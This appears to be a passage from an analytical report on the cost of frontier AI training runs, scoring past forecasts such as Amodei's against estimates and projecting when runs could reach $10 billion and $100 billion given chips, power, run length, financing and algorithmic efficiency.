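The $43,000 figure for GPT-2 is also a different kind of cost. It is based on an assumed 32 TPUs running for about 168 hours, or 5,376 chip-hours. That works out to $8 per chip-hour, which looks like a cloud rental price. Epoch AI's amortized estimate for GPT-2 is $4,000. Using a different cost measure for the starting point can change the growth rate as much as choosing a different model.

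### The billion-dollar projection

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They took GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and multiplied it by 2.4 for each year that followed:

| Date | Projected cost |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | $40 million |
| March 2024 | $96 million |
| March 2025 | $230 million |
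| March 2026 | $553 million |
| Start of 2027 | $1.1 billion |

The projected cost reaches $1 billion in November 2026. With growth at the top of the 90% interval (2.9-fold), it would have reached $1 billion in March 2026, and at the bottom (2.0-fold) it would do so in November 2027.

Uncertainty about GPT-4's cost matters even more. By the study's error ranges, the true figure could be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million. At 2.4-fold growth a year, costs would reach $1 billion in April 2028 starting from the low figure, or in April 2025 starting from the high one. The date also depends on how cost is measured. If renting the chips for GPT-4 would have cost about $80 million, and rental costs grew 2.5-fold a year, the largest run passed $1 billion around the end of 2025.

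Grok 4 is a first test of the projection, which gives about $300 million for July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million to train, two thirds more than projected and slightly more than even 2.9-fold growth would have produced. But that estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and the lower calculation above, $310 million to $350 million, is very close to the projection.

GPT-6 Astra is a later test of the projection, which gives about $860 million for September 2026. The rough estimate for Astra is $940 million, within a range from $500 million for the hardware's owner to $1.2 billion for OpenAI's rental bill. The projection was roughly right, but whether anyone has passed $1 billion yet depends on how cost is measured. Outsiders may also not know about the largest run.

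### Amodei's forecasts

Dario Amodei has made the best-known forecasts of training costs, and as the head of Anthropic he knows what at least one developer spends. In a 2023 interview with the investment firm a16z, he said the most expensive models then cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He expected several developers to have models costing around $1 billion in 2024 and several billion dollars, "perhaps even $10B", in 2025.

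In April 2024 he gave a similar forecast with later dates, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*. He said models already in training, which would come out later in 2024 or early in 2025, were "closer in cost to $1 billion". For 2025 and 2026 he expected costs to move "more towards $5 or $10 billion". Cottier and colleagues paraphrase this as "up to ten billion-dollar training runs", which a reader could take to mean ten runs costing a billion dollars each. Other reports often shorten the forecast to a billion-dollar run in 2024.

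By late 2024, according to the Marketing AI Institute's account of another interview, he thought training runs already cost around $1 billion. He expected them to cost a few billion dollars in 2025 and possibly more than $10 billion in 2026. He also thought companies would want to build $100 billion clusters by 2027, but that is the cost of acquiring a cluster, which can be used for many runs.

The table compares these forecasts with the highest public estimates for final training runs.

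| Forecast | Predicted cost | Highest public estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023, for 2024 | About $1 billion | $50 million (Llama 3.1 405B, amortized) | 20 times too high |
| Amodei, 2023, for 2025 | Several billion, perhaps $10 billion | $500 million (Grok 4, amortized) | At least 6 times too high |
| Amodei, April 2024, for late 2024 or early 2025 | Close to $1 billion | About $390 million (GPT-4.5, rental) | About 2.5 times too high |
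| Amodei, April 2024, for 2025–2026 | $5–10 billion | About $940 million (GPT-6 Astra, rough) | At least 5 times too high |
| Amodei, late 2024, for 2026 | Possibly over $10 billion | About $940 million (GPT-6 Astra, rough) | More than 10 times too high |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024, for the start of 2027 | About $1 billion | About $940 million (GPT-6 Astra, rough) | On track |

The April 2024 forecast for the next generation of models could still have been right, since the cost range for GPT-4.5 goes up to $1.2 billion. The multibillion-dollar forecasts look about two years too early. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year from Astra's $940 million, they will reach $5 billion in the summer of 2028.

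Amodei may have had a different kind of cost in mind. His starting figure of about $100 million, within a factor of two or three, is too low to be acquisition cost, because GPT-4's hardware cost an estimated $800 million. It is compatible with GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million, its rental cost of about $80 million, and its development cost of $140 million to $190 million.

If he meant development cost, the later forecasts look more accurate. In 2024 OpenAI spent about ten times as much on R&D compute as on final training runs. Multiplying Astra's cost by ten gives $9 billion, within the range he forecast for 2025 and 2026. But that multiple includes research for other models. Using Cottier and colleagues' factor of 2.2 instead gives only about $2 billion.

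There is also less evidence about Anthropic's training runs than about those of OpenAI and xAI. Amodei could have based his forecasts on plans that never became public, so a low estimate for known models does not prove him wrong.

Grogan instead compares Amodei's April 2024 forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion with the reported cost of DeepSeek-R1, under $6 million, and concludes that the forecast was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The DeepSeek figure leaves out the training that turned V3 into R1. More importantly, Amodei was forecasting what the leading developers would spend, and a cheap model from another company doesn't show that they spent less. Estimates for the leaders' runs are better evidence, and suggest his forecast for 2025 and 2026 was off by a factor of 5 to 20.

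Grogan also argued in March 2026 that frontier models no longer needed enormous pre-training runs, because GPT-5 had used less pre-training computation than GPT-4.5. Six months later, OpenAI released Astra, which it had trained in its largest run so far.

### A forecast from the early days of scaling

Forecasts from before 2023 are harder to score. Amodei recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues had studied how models improve with more computation when training one cost $1,000 to $10,000. They predicted that the improvement would continue at training costs of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. GPT-2's amortized cost was $4,000 in 2019, so they probably made this forecast around then or earlier.

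The forecast was about capability and did not say when anyone would spend such sums. It has held up well through GPT-4 and later runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but it remains untested at $10 billion. Amodei recalled it years later, when he already knew how much of it had come true, so it deserves less weight than a forecast published in advance.

### When runs could reach $10 billion and $100 billion

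The time a cost takes to reach a given level is

years = ln(target / starting cost) / ln(annual growth factor)

Training costs would have to grow 20-fold from Grok 4's $500 million in July 2025 to reach $10 billion, and 200-fold to reach $100 billion. The table shows when they would reach each level at the published growth rates and at the two ends of the interval for the 2.4-fold trend.

| Growth per year | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | Cost at end of 2030 |
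|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0-fold | Mid-2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2033 | $22 billion |
| **2.4-fold** | Spring 2026 | Late 2028 | Mid-2031 | $61 billion |
| 2.9-fold | Early 2026 | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 | $170 billion |
| **3.5-fold** | Early 2026 | Late 2027 | Late 2029 | $480 billion |

If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, the wait for them to reach any given level is 30% shorter. They reach $10 billion about one year sooner and $100 billion almost two years sooner. The difference in cost on a given date grows much faster because growth compounds. At the higher rate, the cost is about 1.5 times as high after one year and about 8 times as high by the end of 2030.

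A mistake in the starting cost shifts every date in a row by the same amount. If Grok 4 really cost $1 billion, every date on the 2.4-fold row would come nine and a half months earlier. The starting cost therefore matters more than the growth rate for near dates, but less for distant ones.

All four rows put the first $1 billion training run no later than the middle of 2026, but no public estimate of amortized cost confirms that one has happened. A rough estimate puts Astra's cost in September at $940 million. That is 1.9 times the cost of Grok 4, 14 months earlier, or 1.7-fold growth a year. Training computation grew at the same rate, far below its 5-fold trend. Part of the slowdown may come from secrecy about other companies' largest models. Grok 4 was also a tenfold jump over the previous record, so a slower year after it fits the earlier pattern.

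Starting from Astra's cost instead gives later dates. If training costs grow 2.4-fold a year, they reach $10 billion in mid-2029 and $100 billion in early 2032. If they grow 3.5-fold a year, they reach those levels in the summer of 2028 and mid-2030. These dates aren't necessarily better, because Astra's cost is less certain than Grok 4's, but they show that one new data point can move the forecast by half a year or more.

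Some forecasts measure cost growth by model generation instead of by year. An appendix to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists training costs that rise about tenfold with each generation after GPT-3. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.6 years, and at 3.5-fold it takes 1.8 years. If companies release new generations more often than that, either costs must grow faster or each generation must cost less than ten times the last.

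### Projections from 2026

In July 2026 Matsuoka projected that the cost of a frontier training run would rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion or $38 billion by 2030, under two scenarios. In both, training computation grows 2.5-fold a year. In the cheaper scenario, memory prices return to normal from 2028 and the cost per operation falls by 25% a year. In the more expensive one, the memory shortage lasts through 2030 and the cost per operation falls by 10% a year.

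These assumptions reproduce his totals. In the first scenario, costs grow 1.9-fold a year (2.5 × 0.75) and are about 12 times as high after four years. In the second, they grow 2.25-fold a year (2.5 × 0.9) and are about 26 times as high. Starting from Astra's $940 million instead of $1.5 billion would lower the projections to about $12 billion and $24 billion.

The assumption about computation matters more than the one about memory. Matsuoka's 2.5-fold rate is half of what Epoch AI has measured for frontier language models since 2020. He is therefore forecasting a considerable slowdown, which the modest increase from Grok 4 to Astra supports so far. If computation grew 5-fold a year instead and memory prices still returned to normal, a single run in 2030 would cost about $300 billion, six times what OpenAI has committed to all of its computing in 2026 ($50 billion).

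Woodward and Rogoyski cite a consultancy's projection that training a model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, they would reach about $4 billion by then starting from Grok 4, or about $2.7 billion starting from Astra. The projection implies a slowdown from Grok 4 but fits the long-run trend from Astra.

Epoch AI is more optimistic about continued growth. It writes on its dashboard that current trends, including the 3.5-fold increase in training costs, appear "set to continue through 2030". If costs grew at that rate from Grok 4's level, the largest run would cost around $480 billion by the end of 2030. The dashboard doesn't give this figure, and the three inputs behind the trend (more chips, longer runs and better chips) may not all continue at the same rate.

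These projections apply only to developers who keep training the largest models, while the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. They estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 would cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026. Matsuoka expects the cost of matching the previous frontier, by building on open models, to fall to about $5 million by 2030. A frontier run would then cost 3,600 to more than 7,000 times as much as matching the previous frontier, up from about 40 times in 2026.

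## What could slow or speed the growth of training costs

A $10 billion training run looks affordable for the largest AI companies within a few years, but a $100 billion run would strain the supply of chips, electricity and money. In today's data centers, a $100 billion run would need about 43 gigawatts for 100 days. Cost growth may slow well before that point, because developers have little reason to keep making runs longer.

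### Chip supply

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown faster, roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

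That difference can last for some time because the largest runs use a small share of the world's chips. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 GPUs had the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, so Astra's share was under 2%. If computation per run kept growing fivefold a year and the stock of chips 2.5-fold, that share would double every year and reach 100% in about six years.

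A laboratory can also outgrow the market by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied laboratories had less than half. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models and the systems that choose what people see on social media. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If two laboratories start with 20% and keep growing at those rates, their share after *t* years is

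share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

This gives about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the total supply.

Even if chip price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, sustaining fourfold annual growth at that point would require capital expenditure to grow 2.7-fold a year. From Epoch AI's possible starting point of $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and over $7 trillion in 2029, roughly 7% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

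A shortage of chips also raises the price of each chip-hour. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. A shortage can therefore make a training run smaller than planned, yet more expensive than the same run would have been a year earlier.

### Fabs and other slow projects

Making more chips eventually requires building more fabs. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long a laboratory would wait for new computing capacity, depending on how much it wanted. The dollar amounts cover all of a laboratory's computing hardware, not a single training run.

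| Investment in compute | Slowest step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading an existing fab | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

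Upgrading a fab takes two years because new tools take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install them and raise the yield. Building a new fab in the United States takes about three years, plus time for permits and planning. If a company starts planning a fab in late 2026, it may therefore produce few chips there before 2031.

Epoch AI expects investors to expand their investment about tenfold at a time, waiting to see what each expansion earns before paying for the next. If each step adds a year's wait, a laboratory that would otherwise have $1 trillion of computing hardware around 2030 would have it around 2035.

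Events since then don't fit this forecast very well. It was based on OpenAI's compute spending growing 2.2-fold a year, but the company's 2026 commitment of $50 billion is about three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic had signed about $895 billion of future commitments by November 2026, mostly for computing and infrastructure, so it doesn't seem to be waiting for results before committing money. Construction can also go faster than usual, as when xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days. The size of the delay is uncertain too. Epoch AI's article mostly puts it at about a year per tenfold increase, but near the end of the article the figure is eight months.

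Fabs will still take just as long to build. Until new ones open, AI companies can get more wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers. Outbidding them won't help with memory, because AI already dominates demand for the most advanced type. Demand for wafers is also strong. TSMC's customers kept asking for more after the company announced up to $56 billion of spending for 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* TSMC has since raised that budget.

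### How long a run can last

Since 2020, training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, according to Epoch AI. This can't continue indefinitely, because a developer who starts later gets better chips and better training methods.

Suppose better chips and training methods together make each dollar of hardware four times as productive every year. One developer trains a model for 18 months. A rival with the same budget waits nine months, then trains for nine. The rival trains for half as long, but its hardware and methods are 2.8 times as productive. Both finish on the same day, but the rival's model has had 1.4 times as much effective training.

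Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues worked out the best length in *The longest training run* (2022). If productivity grows at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *L* that ends on a fixed date does an amount of work proportional to

*L* × e^(−*gL*)

The first factor is the extra time gained by starting earlier, and the second is the productivity lost. The product is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. The answer depends on what the developer gains by waiting:

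| What improves with time | Best length |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 1.2 years |
| Chips and the developer's budget | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budget | 6.5 months |
| The same, but the developer can add new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

These results use growth rates from 2022 or earlier. Epoch AI has since updated the version that accounts for improvements in chips and methods, assuming that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and methods threefold. The continuous rates are ln 1.35 = 0.30 and ln 3 = 1.10, which add up to 1.40 a year. The best length for a training run is therefore 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6 to 14 months. On the current trend, training runs will reach this length in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

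Once training runs stop getting longer, computation grows only as fast as the hardware used for it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a maximum run length of one year. Training computation had been growing 4.8-fold a year, but it would have grown only 3.2-fold a year if every run had lasted that long.

Cost growth would slow as well, because longer runs use more chip-hours. Dividing the 2.4-fold annual growth in amortized cost by 1.4 gives 1.7-fold annual growth. At that rate, costs starting from the rough estimate of $940 million for Astra would reach $10 billion in early 2031 instead of mid-2029. Developers could avoid the slowdown by adding chips faster, or by training at several sites at once, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cost of each run would then keep growing at the old rate, and the up-front cost of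 the hardware would grow faster.

Part of the slowdown may already have happened. GPT-4's training run lasted 90 to 100 days in 2022. Astra's probably took about 109 days, if its chips ran at 40% utilization, so OpenAI's largest runs may hardly have lengthened in four years. In a study with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI expects run length to grow by only 10 to 20% a year through 2030, because developers want to finish one model and start improving the next. Competition could keep runs at three or four months even though the formula allows more than eight.

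Renting can shorten runs further. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer that can rent as many chips as it likes should wait until just before its deadline and then use a great many at once. The largest laboratories can't really do this because they sign leases for years, which puts them in much the same position as owners.

### Electricity for a multi-billion-dollar run

A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. Spreading the up-front cost over five years gives about $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, which makes it possible to convert the cost of a run into the power it needs:

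| Cost of run to the hardware's owner | Power for a 100-day run | Power for an 8.6-month run |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.4 GW | 0.2 GW |
| $5 billion | 2.1 GW | 0.8 GW |
| $10 billion | 4.3 GW | 1.6 GW |
| $100 billion | 43 GW | 16 GW |

Astra's training run provides a check on this conversion. The run cost the hardware's owner roughly $500 million, which implies a power draw of 0.2 gigawatts over 109 days. That is close to the roughly 0.18 gigawatts that 100,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs and their cooling would draw, based on Matsuoka's power figures.

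Electricity would be a modest part of the cost of a $10 billion training run. A run lasting 100 days would use about 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $800 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Getting a connection that can deliver 4.3 gigawatts, or splitting the run among several sites, is harder than paying for the electricity.

Epoch AI forecasts that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, up from just over 0.1 in 2025. At today's costs, 100 days at that power would cost $9 billion to $37 billion. That range is closer to Matsuoka's projections of $18 billion and $38 billion than to the $61 billion that a run would cost by the end of 2030 if costs grew 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4. The comparison is rough, since newer chips may cost more per gigawatt, and the forecast extends past trends without modeling whether utilities can supply that much electricity.

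Total data center capacity is a looser limit. Epoch AI considers more than 100 gigawatts of AI data centers plausible worldwide by 2030, about half of it in the United States. A $10 billion run would need about 4% of that capacity for 100 days, and a $100 billion run would need 43%. Other developers and everyone using AI would need capacity at the same time.

Single sites are also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power at one data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and the record for computing power has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025, the same amount used to train Astra, and expected it to reach about a million by November 2026. Using the whole million for as long as Astra's training run would cost around $3.8 billion at the same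 cost per operation. Meta's planned Hyperion site would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, so electricity probably won't prevent a run costing several billion dollars.

### Revenue and borrowed money

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together bringing in revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). A $10 billion training run would cost about a tenth of that. However, OpenAI's final training runs used only about 10% of its R&D compute in 2024. A developer that kept to this ratio would spend $100 billion a year on R&D compute to support a $10 billion run, nearly as much as the two companies' combined revenue.

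Revenue has been growing faster than the cost of individual training runs. The two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold in roughly the first eight months of 2026. As long as revenue triples every year and training costs grow 2.4-fold, training will take up a shrinking share of revenue.

Nobody knows how long that can last. As an illustration, not a forecast, You and Bye calculate that if the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. Astra's estimated cost was a little over 2% of OpenAI's annual revenue, which was about $40 billion in August. If revenue growth fell to 50% a year while training costs kept growing 2.4-fold, the largest training run would cost more than 10% of revenue in about three years.

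*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts into computation and finds that its growth stays close to the past rate until about 2028, then slows. OpenAI made those forecasts before it committed $50 billion for 2026, so its plans may have changed.

Laboratories rent much of their hardware, so growth in training costs also depends on the companies that buy it. Epoch AI finds that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing by about 70% a year, while their cash from operations has been growing by 23%. If those trends held, capital expenditure overtook cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, had already dropped from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web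 (2026).

The companies can spend more than they take in and still report a profit, because their accounts spread the cost of equipment over several years. All five were profitable when Epoch AI did its analysis. But to keep expanding at this rate, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up their savings. Fortune (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan expects over $1.1 trillion of capital expenditure and over $900 billion of operating cash flow in 2027, a gap of around $200 billion. The bank also expects high-grade corporate bonds to provide more than $2.1 trillion for data centers over five years, an average of more than $420 billion a year. That would cover the gap if investors keep buying the bonds.

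The debt raised for Anthropic is the best evidence that lenders will fund growth in AI computing. The company announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's computing capacity, about $35 billion for Google's TPUs and $15 billion for five data centers. Companies created for this purpose borrow the money, buy the equipment and lease it out, then repay lenders from the rent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

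But most of these lenders weren't relying on Anthropic alone. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, guarantees part of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. Only $4.5 billion of the TPU loans has no such guarantee, and its interest rate is 8.5%, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. Google supports the data-center loans in a similar way. If demand for AI fell, these suppliers would lose sales at the same time as they had to pay out on the guarantees, and the next program would be harder to finance.

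Matsuoka estimates that the data centers already announced will pay for themselves only if token use doubles every year for four years, assuming the memory traffic needed per token falls by 30% a year. Revenue has recently grown faster than that, but four years is a long time to sustain annual doubling, and a shortfall in demand would probably reduce the money for large training runs.

### The falling cost of a fixed ability

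Better methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed falls threefold a year, with an interval of twofold to sixfold. Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5-fold from a different calculation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

The range is wide partly because few models can be compared directly. To check its main estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match an older one with less computation, and fits a trend line whenever it finds at least three. A line through three models can change a lot if one FLOP estimate is wrong.

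Chips also get cheaper. Together, a threefold yearly saving in computation and a 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chip price-performance cut the cost of training to a fixed ability about 4.5-fold a year. DeepSeek-V3 closely fits this rate. It came out 21 months after GPT-4, and its $5.6 million rental cost was a fourteenth of GPT-4's estimated $80 million, so the cost fell 4.6-fold a year if V3 was about as capable. But DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of a stronger model, so some of the saving depended on that model's training.

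Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. That figure shouldn't be used to project training costs, because the price of using a model also depends on competition, profit margins and the software that serves users.

Small developers may also save less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates, by extrapolating from smaller experiments, that two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers replaced an older kind of network with the transformer and rebalanced model size against the amount of training data. Both changes save more in larger runs, so developers got much of the benefit because they were scaling up.

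One view is that cheaper training will reduce spending, because customers will settle for models that are good enough. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls 4.5-fold a year, a rival could match Astra one year later for about $210 million. Astra's developer would have less time to charge a high price, and less reason to spend $5 billion on the next model. Matsuoka compares future frontier models to luxury cars, which only a minority of buyers need. He gives a 25% probability to a scenario he calls a "commoditization crash".

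Others expect developers to use the savings to train better models. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when something gets cheaper and people use so much more of it that their total spending rises. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes falling costs and rising total spending in the computing market. Matsuoka gives a similar scenario a 20% probability.

Frontier training has followed the second pattern so far. If computation grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective computation grows 15-fold. Its price falls only 4.5-fold, so spending rises about 3.3-fold. Using the models also follows this pattern. According to Gundlach and colleagues, running the newest frontier models on benchmarks gets 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, even though reaching any fixed score gets cheaper.

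Leading developers have therefore responded to cheaper training by training more. This could change if larger runs stopped producing models that customers would pay extra for. OpenAI used a saving to make a smaller run for GPT-5, but it later trained Astra with far more computation.

Gains in efficiency may also depend on growth in computing. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find better methods mainly by running experiments, so in their model, halving the growth of computing eventually halves the rate of progress in methods. The model excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research without much extra computing, which could make the cost of reaching a given level of ability fall much faster.

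### Experiments, reinforcement learning and use

A company can spend much more on computing without making its largest training run much bigger. If R&D still takes half of OpenAI's compute budget in 2026, the company's spending on R&D compute will have grown about fivefold in two years. Astra's final training run, by contrast, cost only about twice as much as all the final runs of 2024 combined.

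Reinforcement learning can make a run more expensive without increasing its FLOP count, because it uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. If utilization is 10% for reinforcement learning and 40% for pre-training, raising reinforcement learning's share of the operations from 20% to 50% adds 56% to the chip-hours. Forecasts that convert FLOP to dollars at a constant rate would leave out this added cost. Epoch AI expects developers to keep scaling up reinforcement learning, which is one reason it thinks training computation can still grow four- to fivefold a year.

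Training also competes for chips with the work of serving customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so better hardware may relieve some of the pressure.

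When chips are scarce, a developer that uses them for training gives up the revenue it could have earned by using them to serve customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had about $1.70 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. At that ratio, a $1 billion training run would mean giving up $1.7 billion in sales, assuming customers would have bought all the extra capacity. The amount could be higher, because only part of Anthropic's compute serves customers.

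A laboratory could also give training a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI suggested in September 2025 that this could let developers keep increasing training computation fivefold a year for another one or two years. Training Astra used computing power equal to about 15% of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, so the company could have made a run several times as large by cutting back on experiments and serving users. It apparently chose not to, since Astra took less than twice as much computation as Grok 4.
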